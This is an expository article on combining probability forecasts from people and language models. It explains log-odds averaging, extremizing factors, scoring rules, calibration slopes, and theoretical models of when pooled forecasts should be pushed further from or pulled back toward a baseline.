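# Extremizing aggregated forecasts from people and language models

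## How forecasts are pooled, extremized and scored

A probability forecast states how likely an event is on a scale from 0% to 100%, such as a 70% chance that a central bank cuts rates in March. When several forecasters answer the same question, their answers usually have to be combined into one number, called the pooled forecast or aggregate. Extremizing corrects that number by pushing it further from a starting point such as 50%, so that 70% might become 80% and 30% might become 20%. The usual reason is that the average forecast of people who each know something different tends to be too cautious. Extremizing was developed for crowds of human forecasters. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer the same questions, and it is unclear whether the correction suits crowds that include them.

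### Odds and log odds

Much of the arithmetic is easier with odds than with probabilities. Odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, p/(1 − p). A probability of 80% is odds of 4 (four to one), 50% is odds of 1, and 20% is odds of one quarter. Taking the natural logarithm gives the log odds, which are 0 at 50%, about 1.39 at 80%, and about −1.39 at 20%. Log odds have no upper or lower limit. They are about 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%, so the step between those two forecasts is bigger than the step from 50% to 80%, even though it is only 0.9 percentage points. That seems right, since a forecaster at 99% expects to be wrong ten times as often as one at 99.9%.

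Log odds are also the natural unit for the strength of evidence, as Eric Neyman explains in his thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). Suppose a clue is twice as likely to appear when the event is going to happen as when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability, that clue doubles the odds, whatever the forecaster's starting probability. A forecaster at 50% moves to 67% and one at 90% moves to 95%, but in log odds both increase by 0.69.

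### Three kinds of average

If three forecasters say 60%, 70% and 80%, the arithmetic mean and the median (the middle value) are both 70%. Converting each forecast to log odds (0.41, 0.85 and 1.39), averaging those (0.88) and converting back gives the log-odds mean, which is about 70.7%. Papers also call this the logarithmic pool or the geometric mean of odds, because averaging the logarithms of the odds is equivalent to taking their geometric mean.

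With forecasts this close together the choice hardly matters. It matters a good deal once somebody is nearly sure. If the third forecaster says 99% instead of 80%, the median stays at 70%, the arithmetic mean rises to 76%, and the log-odds mean jumps to 88%. Whether that jump is good news depends on whether the third forecaster knows something or is just reckless. (A forecast of exactly 0% or 100% breaks the method altogether, since its log odds are infinite. In practice people clip such forecasts to something slightly less absolute first.)

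Neyman gives an example where the log-odds approach is clearly better. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second. Each assigns almost no probability to the bed they checked and splits the rest evenly between the other two. The arithmetic mean gives the third bed a probability of just under 50%, while the logarithmic pool gives it about 95%.

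Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that the arithmetic mean is exactly correct when the forecasts describe alternative cases of which only one applies. If a contract has two equally plausible readings, and the event has a 30% chance under one and an 80% chance under the other, its overall probability is 55%. When 30% and 80% are instead two opinions about the same case, other rules become relevant. Averaging the log-odds gives 57%, and multiplying the odds gives 63%.

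### The extremizing formula

Extremizing adds one step to the log-odds mean:

log odds of the pooled forecast = d × (mean of the forecasters' log odds)

The number d is the extremizing factor, and d = 1 leaves the forecast unchanged. In the example of 60%, 70% and 80%, the mean log odds were 0.88. Multiplying by d = 1.73, a value that has some theoretical support, gives 1.52, which converts back to about 82%, higher than any of the three individual forecasts. A factor below 1 anti-extremizes, which means it moves the pooled forecast toward 50%. In this example, d = 0.5 would give 61%.

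Some authors loosely call the log-odds mean "extremizing" because it is often closer to 0 or 1 than the arithmetic mean. Here, the log-odds mean counts as a way of averaging, and "extremizing" refers only to cases where d is above 1.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, write the correction differently, as

new p = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

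a form they trace back to work by Karmarkar in 1978. It looks unrelated but isn't. Divide the new p by 1 minus the new p, and the odds come out as the old odds raised to the power a. Take logarithms, and a drops down to become a multiplier of the log odds, which is d under another name. Baron and colleagues average the probabilities first and transform the result, so the outcome differs slightly: starting from the arithmetic mean of 70%, a factor of 1.73 gives 81% where the log-odds route gave 82%. In the same year Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, built an aggregator with a single parameter and applied it to forecasts from more than 1,300 experts. A single parameter leaves little room for overfitting, meaning a fit to the accidents of one set of questions. It can still come out below 1. Baron and colleagues report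 cases where the best value did, presumably because the forecasts were much too extreme to begin with.

Machine-learning researchers know the same operation as Platt scaling, a standard repair for systems whose probabilities are too timid or too bold. It fits a straight line to past forecasts and outcomes:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

Here a is an intercept, unrelated to the exponent above. When a is zero, the formula only multiplies the log odds by b, which is extremizing with d = b. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version, that Platt scaling of the log-odds mean with no intercept is identical to the extremizing formula.

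These methods all push forecasts away from 50%, and some authors build that into the definition. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) defines extremizing as moving a probability toward the nearer end of the scale. But 50% is only a convenient default. In *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, Satopää and Ungar (2015) give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have evidently seen something that points to rain, so the correction should raise the forecast, but multiplying its log odds by a factor greater than 1 lowers it.

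The remedy is to measure distance from a baseline, the probability that the information common to all the forecasters supports:

pooled log odds = baseline log odds + d × (mean log odds − baseline log odds)

Jaime Sevilla's post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* uses this version and notes that the ordinary formula is the special case where the baseline is 50%. With d = 1.73, a pooled rain forecast of 30% becomes 39% if the baseline is 20%, but 19% if the baseline is 50%. An intercept in Platt scaling can have the same effect as the baseline, as long as one baseline fits every question.

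### Scoring a forecast

Researchers test whether a correction helped by comparing forecasts with outcomes. The most common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

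The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, though many papers flip the sign so that lower is better, as with the Brier score. The table gives both scores for five forecasts, including the example before and after extremizing.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Log score, event happens | Log score, it doesn't |
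|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70.7% (log-odds mean) | 0.086 | 0.500 | −0.35 | −1.23 |
| 82.1% (extremized, d = 1.73) | 0.032 | 0.674 | −0.20 | −1.72 |
| 99% | 0.000 | 0.980 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.00 | −6.91 |

Going from 70.7% to 82.1% improves the Brier score by 0.054 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.174 if it doesn't, so the change improves the expected score only if events of this kind happen more than about 76% of the time. The threshold for the log score is nearly the same, about 77%. The two scores differ more near the ends of the scale. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, so its penalty for a miss is hardly larger at 99.9% than at 99%. The log score's penalty is 50% larger at 99.9% than at 99%, and infinite at 100%. An aggressive extremizing factor can therefore have an acceptable Brier score and a terrible log score.

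Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Neyman gives an example of a plausible rule that isn't proper. If a weather forecaster who gives rain a probability of p is paid p when it rains and 1 − p when it doesn't, they do best to say 100% whenever they think rain is even slightly more likely than not. This rule would reward extremizing whether or not it was justified.

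On real questions, the choice of average has mostly made little difference for language models. Karger and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, the paper behind a continually updated public test of forecasting systems, pooled forecasts from their three best models. The median scored 0.197 and the geometric mean 0.194, each with an uncertainty of more than 0.02. (They also list a "geometric mean of log odds", at 0.194. The name can't be literal, because log odds are negative below 50% and a geometric mean needs positive numbers.) The choice can matter more for human crowds. Alur and colleagues rescored a survey of the general public on ForecastBench questions, with about 49 answers per question, and the median scored 0.145 against 0.159 for the arithmetic mean. For superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments, the gap shrank to about 0.001.

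### Calibration

Scores combine several qualities of a forecast. Calibration is one of these qualities, and it measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster says 70% on a hundred occasions and the event happens on about 70 of them, those forecasts are well calibrated. If it happens on 80, the forecaster was too cautious, and if it happens on 60, the forecaster was overconfident. A well-calibrated forecaster may still know little. Someone who forecasts a 20% chance of rain every day, in a region where it rains on 20% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

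The calibration slope measures this. It is the slope b from Platt scaling, used here as a diagnosis, and comes from regressing outcomes on the log odds of the forecasts. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) explains that for medical risk scores, a slope of 1 is ideal, below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and above 1 means they are not extreme enough. If a forecaster says 80% for events that happen 70% of the time, and 20% for events that happen 30% of the time, the true log odds are 0.85 where the forecaster's were 1.39, so the slope is 0.61. If the forecaster instead says 70% and 30% for events that happen 80% and 20% of the time, the slope is 1.64. Psychologists fit the same line to human judgments and call it the "linear in log-odds" model, as in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026). *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*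 (2026) fits it to trades in prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast.

With the intercept at zero, the slope fitted to a pooled forecast is exactly the extremizing factor that would have given the best log score on those questions. The next batch of questions may call for a different factor. The slope describes the pool rather than its members, so it can be above 1 even when every forecaster in the pool is perfectly calibrated.

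### How a language model forecasts

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text. Its training data ends at some date, so a forecasting system built on one usually adds a news search. The model reads the question, writes search queries, reads the articles they return, sometimes searches again, reasons in writing and gives a probability. Two runs on the same question often produce different probabilities, partly by chance and partly because the searches return different articles, so builders run the model several times and average the results.

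The AIA Forecaster, from the investment firm Bridgewater's AIA Labs, uses ten such runs. A further run of the model, the supervisor, looks for disagreements among the ten and does extra searches to settle them. It overrides their average only when it is highly confident. The last step is Platt scaling. On 498 ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues measured a Brier score of 0.1182 for a single run and 0.1140 for the mean of ten, before any other adjustment. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, describe a simpler rival system from xAI, the developer of the Grok models. It takes the plain arithmetic mean of eight independent runs, with no supervisor or calibration step. Both systems are near the top of ForecastBench's leaderboard, but only the AIA Forecaster extremizes its forecasts.

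A mixed crowd combines a few systems like these with a few dozen people. The systems may have read the same news as the people, or as each other, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They may also be more or less overconfident than the people. Extremizing has helped human crowds, but should a mixed crowd's pooled forecast be extremized more than a human crowd's, less, or not at all?

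## Theory: why an average of partly independent forecasts is too cautious

The theory of extremizing began when Baron and colleagues, who were collecting people's forecasts of international events, were surprised to find that moving the average forecast toward 0% or 100% improved its Brier score. They suspected an effect of the probability scale that doesn't apply to the median, but extremizing improved the median too. They concluded that two separate effects make an average too cautious, and that using the median removes only one of them.

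### Random error and missing information

The first is random error near the ends of the scale. Suppose the best available forecast is 90% and three forecasters aim at it. One hits it, one is too high by 1.5 in log odds, and one is too low by the same amount, so they say 90%, 97.6% and 66.8%. Their arithmetic mean is 84.8%. The errors cancel in log odds but not in probability, because a forecast of 90% has ten points of room above it and ninety below. The median and the log-odds mean are both exactly 90%, so neither needs a correction. (The log-odds mean escapes only if errors really are symmetric in log odds. The median needs less: errors just have to be high as often as they are low.)

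The second is that each forecaster lacks what the others know. Someone who has seen two pieces of evidence, both pointing strongly to yes, may still say only 60%, because the evidence they haven't seen could point the other way. This caution is sensible and can make them well calibrated. But if a hundred people all say 60% for different reasons, anyone who knew all the reasons would be far more confident than 60%. The arithmetic mean, the median and the log-odds mean of a hundred 60s are all 60%, so none of these averages fixes the problem.

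Baron and colleagues model the second effect as shrinkage. Each forecaster starts at log odds of 0, receives a noisy signal, and moves only part of the way toward it, which multiplies the signal's log odds by some number c below 1. An extremizing factor of 1/c undoes this, so the right factor is 2 if forecasters move halfway.

Since random error doesn't affect the median, the best extremizing factor for the median should reflect only the shrinkage. Baron and colleagues applied this idea to 80 two-option questions from the first year of their study, splitting the forecasters on each question by self-rated expertise.

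| Forecasters | Average used | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |

Consistent with the theory, the mean needs more extremizing than the median, and forecasts from people who think they know less need more than forecasts from people who think they know a lot. In the model, the experts' median factor of 1.78 implies that they kept 56% of the log odds (1/1.78), compared with 43% for the others. I'd treat those percentages as illustrative.

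Baron and colleagues fitted the factors to the same questions they scored, so the scores in the "after" column look better than they would on new questions. A series of unsurprising outcomes would also raise the best factor. They also warn that overconfidence works in the opposite direction and could cancel or reverse the effect.

### A proof that needs no psychology

The second reason is a mathematical fact about calibrated forecasts that holds however the forecasters arrive at them. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of two or more distinct, calibrated forecasts is itself uncalibrated. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera published a related result in 1995. A simple version of the argument uses only variances, which measure how widely a quantity varies across questions, and covariances, which measure how closely two quantities vary together.

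For each question in a large set with a common base rate, let Y be the outcome (1 or 0), X one forecaster's probability, and A the plain average of all the forecasters' probabilities.

1. Since the forecaster is calibrated, Y averages X at every value of X, so X times Y equals X times X on average over the questions. Subtracting the squared base rate from both sides gives covariance(X, Y) = variance(X).
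2. The covariance of A with Y is the average of the individual covariances. By step 1 that equals the average of the individual variances, V.
3. Averaging cancels out disagreement, so A varies less than its members do. Its variance is V − D, where D is the average squared distance between the individual forecasts and A on the same question.

The slope from regressing outcomes on the average forecast is therefore

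slope = V / (V − D)

which is above 1 unless D is zero, and D is zero only if everyone agrees on every question. By step 1, a calibrated forecast has a slope of exactly 1. So the average is too cautious: outcomes move further from the base rate than it does.

For example, suppose two calibrated forecasters each say 70% on half the questions and 30% on the other half, with no correlation between them. Each forecast is 20 points from the base rate of 50%, so V is 0.04. They disagree half the time, so D is 0.02 and the slope is 2. If the event happens half the time when they disagree, it must happen 90% of the time when both say 70% for the forecasters to be calibrated, but the average of their forecasts is only 70%.

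*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) shows that the same disagreement also determines the gap between the score the average forecast implies and the score it actually gets. The result covers the Brier score and a family of related scores, but not the log score. In the example, a forecast of 70% implies an expected Brier score of 0.21, which is what each forecaster gets. The average implies 0.23, because it is often 50%, but it actually scores 0.19. The gap of 0.04 is twice D. The result requires only that each forecaster's expected score match their actual score on average, which is a weaker condition than calibration.

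The more a calibrated forecaster knows, the more their probabilities vary: one who knows nothing gives the base rate every time, and one who knows everything says 0% or 100%. A pooled forecast that used everyone's information would therefore vary at least as much as the forecasts of the best-informed member, but an average varies no more than those of the most variable member. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* makes this argument and extends it to the median, which also reduces variation. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* states that means are "almost never" efficient ways to pool predictions based on different information.

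Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) point out in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that it is best to combine the forecasters' information and make one forecast from all of it. Extremizing is the fallback when only the probabilities are available. They also note that real forecasts are hardly ever ideal, and that the caution added by averaging helps when the individual forecasts are overconfident.

### How far to push

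The proof also says how much to extremize, at least in the simplest case. Suppose all n forecasters have the same variance and every pair has the same forecast correlation r. The variance of their average is then V × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and dividing V by that gives

linear factor = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This factor multiplies the average's distance from the base rate in probability, not in log odds:

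pooled probability = base rate + factor × (average probability − base rate)

| Forecast correlation r | 2 forecasters | 10 forecasters | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

The extremizing factor never exceeds 1/r, so once the crowd is moderately large, correlation matters much more than the number of forecasters. The average of a thousand forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 needs less extremizing than the average of two with a correlation of 0.5.

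A simulation in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* agrees with the formula. Five forecasters each held between 12% and 20% of the relevant information. When their information did not overlap, the best factor was 5.01, compared with 5 from the formula. When they all shared one block of information that made up about three quarters of what a typical forecaster knew, the best factor fell to 1.30.

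The benefit fell even more sharply. With no overlap, extremizing cut the squared error of the best weighted average from 0.70 to 0.20. With the shared block, it cut the error only from 0.79 to 0.78. Adding up four of the forecasts and subtracting three times the fifth would have cut it to 0.68. The fifth forecaster knew only the shared block, so the subtraction removed the extra copies of it. Extremizing an average can't do this because it scales up private and shared information together.

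This also applies to forecasters that aren't human. The same paper used regression models to predict the strength of concrete from its age and ingredients. When two models used entirely different measurements, the best factor was 1.70, which cut the squared error from 156 to 133. When two models shared some measurements, the best factor was 1.44, and the error fell only from 177 to 170.

The linear formula can produce impossible probabilities. With a base rate of 50%, an average of 80% and a factor of 2, it gives 110%. This is one reason to work in log odds, where the same idea has a more natural interpretation.

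### Adding up evidence from a baseline

Suppose everyone starts from the same baseline and then sees one private piece of evidence. Suppose also that these pieces are independent given the outcome, like the errors of two separate medical tests on the same patient. Each forecaster's distance from the baseline, in log odds, is then exactly the strength of their evidence. The right pool adds these distances together:

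pooled log odds = baseline log odds + sum of (each forecaster's log odds − baseline log odds)

A sum is n times a mean, so adding everyone's evidence is the same as extremizing the average from the baseline with d = n. Averaging the log odds instead gives each person's evidence only 1/n of its full weight.

Suppose the baseline is 20% and two forecasters both say 40%. Each has moved from odds of 1/4 to 2/3, so each has evidence that multiplies the odds by 8/3. Applying both pieces of evidence gives 1/4 × 8/3 × 8/3 = 16/9, or 64%. Extremizing from 50% with the same factor of 2 instead squares the odds of 2/3, which gives 4/9, or 31%. As with the rain forecast of 30%, this moves the average in the wrong direction. If 64% is right, forecasting 31% adds 0.11 to the expected Brier score, while leaving the average at 40% adds 0.06.

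This reversal happens whenever the average falls between the baseline and 50%. That will be common for questions about rare events, where even alarmed forecasters often give probabilities below 50%.

The baseline has to include all the evidence the forecasters share, which may be more than a historical frequency. Suppose both people in the example still forecast 40%, but they read the same article, and it alone justified moving from 20% to 30%. The baseline is now 30%, their private evidence is weaker, and the right pooled forecast is 51% instead of 64%. If the article justified the whole move to 40%, they have no private evidence and the pooled forecast should stay at 40%.

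*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* suggests using the past frequency of a repeated event as the starting probability. A one-off political question has no such record, so somebody has to judge what probability the common information supports.

The baseline also matters for measuring the correlation r. If half the questions in a set are easy and everybody puts them near 1%, all the forecasts will rise and fall together from question to question, and r will be close to 1 even if the forecasters know quite different things about the hard questions. The variance proof works within any group of questions that share a baseline, so the formula should use the correlation between the forecasters' distances from the baseline.

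With a baseline of 50%, evidence-adding combines two forecasts of 70% into odds of 7/3 × 7/3, or 84%, rather than the 90% in the earlier example. The answers differ because the earlier example assumed uncorrelated forecasts, while evidence-adding assumes evidence that is independent given the outcome. Such evidence still produces correlated forecasts. For example, two accurate medical tests tend to agree because both respond to the same disease. For forecasters who say 70% or 30%, the correlation is 0.16. Putting it into the linear formula gives a factor of 1.72 and a pooled forecast of 84% again.

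### The partial-information model

Forecasts can be completely uncorrelated when the outcome depends on a total and each forecaster sees a different part of it. In an election, for example, one person may have seen the count in some districts and another the count in the rest. The candidate wins if their margins across all districts add up to more than zero. If the districts are unrelated, the two people's information is also unrelated, even though both parts help decide the result.

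Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, build a general model along these lines. Many small pieces of information count for or against an event, and the event happens if their total is positive. The total follows a normal distribution with variance 1. Each forecaster sees a share δ of the pieces, adds them up, and gives the correct probability, given what they saw, that the full total is positive. The share of one forecaster's information that another also has is λ.

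Suppose two forecasters each hold 30% of the total information and both say 70%. A probability of 70% corresponds to 0.524 on the standard normal curve. This equals each forecaster's visible sum divided by the standard deviation of what they can't see, which is √0.7, or about 0.837. Each visible sum is therefore 0.524 × 0.837 = 0.439.

If the two forecasters' information doesn't overlap, together they have seen 60% of all the information, and the evidence in it adds up to 0.877. The unseen 40% has a standard deviation of 0.632. Dividing 0.877 by 0.632 gives 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 92% under the standard normal distribution. If their information overlaps completely, the second forecast repeats the first, and the combined forecast stays at 70%.

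When half of each forecaster's evidence is shared, the pooled forecast falls in between. Adding the two visible sums would count the shared pieces twice, so the model divides the total by 1 + λ, or 1.5, which leaves 0.585. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.775, so the pooled forecast is 77%. The two forecasters jointly hold 45% of the information, but their forecasts reveal only 40%, because nobody can tell from two probabilities which part of the evidence was shared.

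For n forecasters with equal information and equal overlap, the model multiplies the average position on the normal curve by

g × √(1 − δ) / √(1 − gδ), where g = n / (1 + (n − 1)λ)

The fraction g is the linear factor from before, with overlap in place of correlation. The table shows the formula's results for forecasters who each hold 30% of the information and all say 70%, along with the log-odds factor d that would produce the same pooled forecast.

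| Overlap λ | Pool of 2 | d for 2 | Pool of 10 | d for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 2.8 | impossible | – |
| Half | 77% | 1.5 | 88% | 2.4 |
| Three quarters | 73% | 1.2 | 77% | 1.4 |
| Full | 70% | 1.0 | 70% | 1.0 |

(Ten forecasters who each hold 30% of the information must overlap.) With no overlap, the factor for two forecasters is 2.8, higher than the 2 that adding their evidence would allow. This is because each new part of the total information adds evidence and leaves less unseen information that could overturn it. If two forecasters each held a different half of the information, their forecasts together would determine the outcome with certainty.

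Satopää and colleagues infer that crowds need more extremizing when they are larger, more expert and more diverse, and less when members collaborate or share sources. The point about expertise seems to conflict with Baron and colleagues' finding that experts need less. Under the model, the two are compatible because experts usually share more of what they know. Teams of superforecasters, for example, are well informed but exchange information constantly, so each member's forecast already reflects most of what the team knows, and their average needs little or no extremizing.

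*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* compares the average with the forecast of an imaginary "oracle" who has all the group's information. As long as some member knows less than the oracle, moving the average slightly away from 50% is more likely to help than to hurt on any given question. Even within the model, it can still hurt, because the oracle is sometimes less confident than the average, or on the other side of 50%.

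The model assumes calibrated forecasters and, in its basic form, a starting probability of 50%, although shifting the threshold for the event allows any other. Its simplest formula also treats all forecasters as interchangeable. One can estimate δ and λ from the forecasts on a single question by treating forecasts far from 50% as a sign of knowledge and similar forecasts as a sign of overlapping information. However, a forecaster far from 50% may be overconfident rather than well informed.

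Knowing how much the forecasters' information overlaps isn't always enough to determine the right pooled forecast. Satopää and colleagues give an example with four equally likely situations, A, B, C and D. One forecaster learns whether the situation is one of A and B, and the other learns whether it is one of A and C. The event has a 90% chance in A, 50% in B and C, and 10% in D. If both forecasters learn that the answer is yes, each says 70%, but the situation must be A, so the right pooled forecast is 90%. If the chances are instead 80%, 60%, 60% and 0%, both forecasters still say 70%, and their forecasts are still calibrated and uncorrelated, but the right pooled forecast is 80%. With chances of 100%, 40%, 40% and 20%, it is 100%. No formula that uses only the forecasts and their correlation can distinguish these cases.

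### One pool of people and one pool of machines

For a mixed crowd, the simplest approach is to pool the people and the language models separately, calibrate each pool, and treat the results as two forecasters. If the two pools have equal variance, the linear factor is 2/(1 + r), where r is now the correlation between the pools. If both pools forecast 70% and the baseline is 50%, the combined forecast should be 77% if r is 0.5, 72% if r is 0.8 and 71% if r is 0.9. The number of people or model runs in each pool no longer matters, because calibrating each pool already accounts for it.

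Equal variance is a strong assumption. If the human forecasts reflect all the information in the model forecasts and more, the best combination of two calibrated pools is the human pool alone. Averaging in the models would make the forecast less accurate, and extremizing afterwards would recover only part of the lost accuracy. The same holds with the roles reversed.

Adding language model forecasts to an average of human forecasts can raise or lower the amount of extremizing required. If all forecasts have equal variance, the linear factor is 1 divided by the average correlation over all pairs, counting each forecaster's correlation with itself as 1. In an invented example, ten people have a correlation of 0.6 between any two of them, and ten runs of one language model have a correlation of 0.95. The factor is 1.56 for the people alone and 1.05 for the model runs alone. If each person's correlation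 with each run is 0.6, the factor for all twenty forecasts is 1.43, which is lower than for the people alone. If that correlation is 0.4, the factor rises to 1.67. Adding the runs leaves the people's factor unchanged when the correlation is about 0.48.

Adding language models to a crowd of calibrated forecasters therefore raises the average correlation between forecasts if the models are near-copies of one another, but lowers it if they add information the people missed.

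## Theory: overconfident forecasters and unknown overlap

Those factors are based on the assumption that every forecaster is calibrated, but many aren't. An overconfident forecaster's probabilities should move toward the baseline. Averaging leaves the pooled forecast too close to the baseline and overconfidence pushes it away, so the right factor depends on which effect is bigger.

### The break-even point

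Suppose every forecaster has a calibration slope of b, measured here on probabilities instead of log odds. If b is 0.8, a forecast 20 points above the base rate should be only 16 points above it. This changes one step of the variance proof: the covariance between a forecast and the outcome is now b times the forecast's variance. The rest carries over, so the best factor becomes

linear factor = b × n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

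For two forecasters this is 2b/(1 + r), which is above 1 only if b is above (1 + r)/2.

| Forecast correlation r | Break-even b | Factor if b = 1 | Factor if b = 0.9 | Factor if b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

The factors below 1 call for anti-extremizing. For example, in the cell where r and b are both 0.8, two forecasters might both say 70% on a question with a baseline of 50%. Either forecast alone should be shrunk to 66%. Because the forecasters don't share all their information, their agreement raises the pooled forecast to 67.8%, which is still below the 70% they both gave. The factor of 0.89 is the product of 1.11 for private information and 0.8 for overconfidence.

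The break-even slope is lower for larger crowds because averaging more forecasts makes the average more cautious. With a correlation of 0.8, the break-even slope is 0.90 for two forecasters and 0.82 for ten, and it never falls below 0.80.

For one pool of people and one pool of language models with equal variance, b is the average of the two slopes. If the people's slope is 1.1 and the models' is 0.8, b is 0.95 and the break-even correlation is 0.9. Recalibrating each pool first would be better, though, because a single factor can't push the people's forecasts outward while pulling the models' inward.

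Anyone with a record of past questions can fit the factor directly, much as Platt scaling does, instead of estimating b and r separately. Powell, Satopää and colleagues (2022), in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, point out that an ordinary regression of outcomes on past averages is enough. The fitted factor is specific to the crowd that produced the record, so adding a few language models to a human crowd makes the old estimate unreliable.

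### Noise and exaggeration

The same slope can come from different faults. Suppose several runs of a language model use the same evidence, and each run adds random noise with a quarter of the variance of the calibrated forecast. Then b and r are both 0.8. Averaging more runs cancels more of the noise, so the best factor rises from 0.89 for two runs to 0.98 for ten, and approaches 1.

Now suppose the runs have no noise, but each forecast is 25% too far from the base rate. The slope is again 0.8, but the correlation is 1. The best factor stays at 0.8 however many runs there are, because averaging reduces noise but doesn't correct exaggeration.

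### Anti-extremizing calibrated forecasts

Overconfidence isn't the only reason to anti-extremize. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) derives the best pooled forecast from a model of the information calibrated experts have. In the model, the aggregator and all the experts know the baseline. Each expert also has private information, and all the experts may share information that the aggregator lacks.

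In one of their examples, two analysts each look at two past loans and forecast the probability that the next one will default. Before they see any loans, every default rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible, so the baseline is 50%. The correct forecast is (defaults + 1)/(loans + 2), so an analyst who saw two defaults says 75% and an analyst who saw one says 50%.

| The two forecasts | Average | Best forecast, four different loans | Best forecast, one loan in common |
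|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 75% | 75% | 83% | 80% |
| 75% and 50% | 62.5% | 67% | 60% |

In the bottom row, if the analysts looked at four different loans, three defaulted and the best forecast is 67%. If they had one loan in common, it must have defaulted, because the first analyst saw only defaults. Together they then saw three loans and two defaults, so the best forecast is 60%. The average of 62.5% is too high because it counts the shared default twice, and this double-counting outweighs the usual caution.

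Anti-extremizing can be right even when the forecasters share nothing but the baseline. Suppose the baseline is 10%, and two forecasters with independent evidence say 4% and 25%. In odds, the lower forecast is 0.375 times the baseline and the higher one is 3 times the baseline. Multiplying the baseline odds by both factors gives 11%, which is much closer to the baseline than the average of 14.5%. The two pieces of evidence nearly cancel, but the average is still well above the baseline because a probability can fall at most 10 points below 10% and can rise much further above it.

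Real forecasts show the same pattern. In *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, the published version of the work, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2022) report that their method anti-extremized 18% to 73% of forecasts, depending on the data set. It anti-extremized much more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate.

The 2017 version gives more detail on two data sets. Three machine-learning models predicted defaults on about 1.06 million mortgages and defects in about 73,000 used cars. The fitted rule moved the average further from the base rate for 79.6% of the mortgages and 81.3% of the cars. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the rule also gave the best model the most weight. When that model was less extreme than the others, the extra weight alone could move the result closer to the base rate and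 make the rule count as anti-extremizing.

The size of the stretch is more informative. The fitted rules were nearly linear, and the weights on the three models added up to 1.06 for mortgages and 1.08 for cars, which is roughly what the linear formula gives for three calibrated forecasters with a correlation of 0.9. A correlation that high makes sense for models that all learned from the same records. The benefit was also small. On mortgages, the log score (lower is better) was 0.2347 for the plain average, 0.2337 for the best single model and 0.2327 for the fitted rule.

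Lichtendahl and colleagues assume that experts are calibrated and recommend recalibrating any who aren't before pooling their forecasts. If the experts are also interchangeable, their weights in the general model add up to the linear factor for calibrated forecasters, where r is the correlation between the experts' information.

### When nobody knows the overlap

All these formulas require a value for the overlap, which is often unknown. The goal in robust aggregation theory is to find rules that perform well in the worst case. The aggregator picks a rule, then an imaginary adversary who knows the rule chooses what information the forecasters have.

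*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2017) proves that with no limits on the adversary, no aggregation rule has a better worst case than always answering 50%. The counterexample amounts to two people who each see one of two fair coin flips and forecast whether the flips differ. Each can only say 50%, even though the two flips together determine the answer.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, exclude such cases by assuming that the experts' information has diminishing returns. Their exact condition, called projective substitutes, is that telling any two groups of experts what one more expert knows never makes one group worse at predicting what the other believes.

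The coin flips violate this condition. The person who saw the second flip always believes 50%, so the person who saw the first can predict that belief perfectly. Once the second person also learns the first flip, they know the answer, and the first person can no longer predict the second person's belief.

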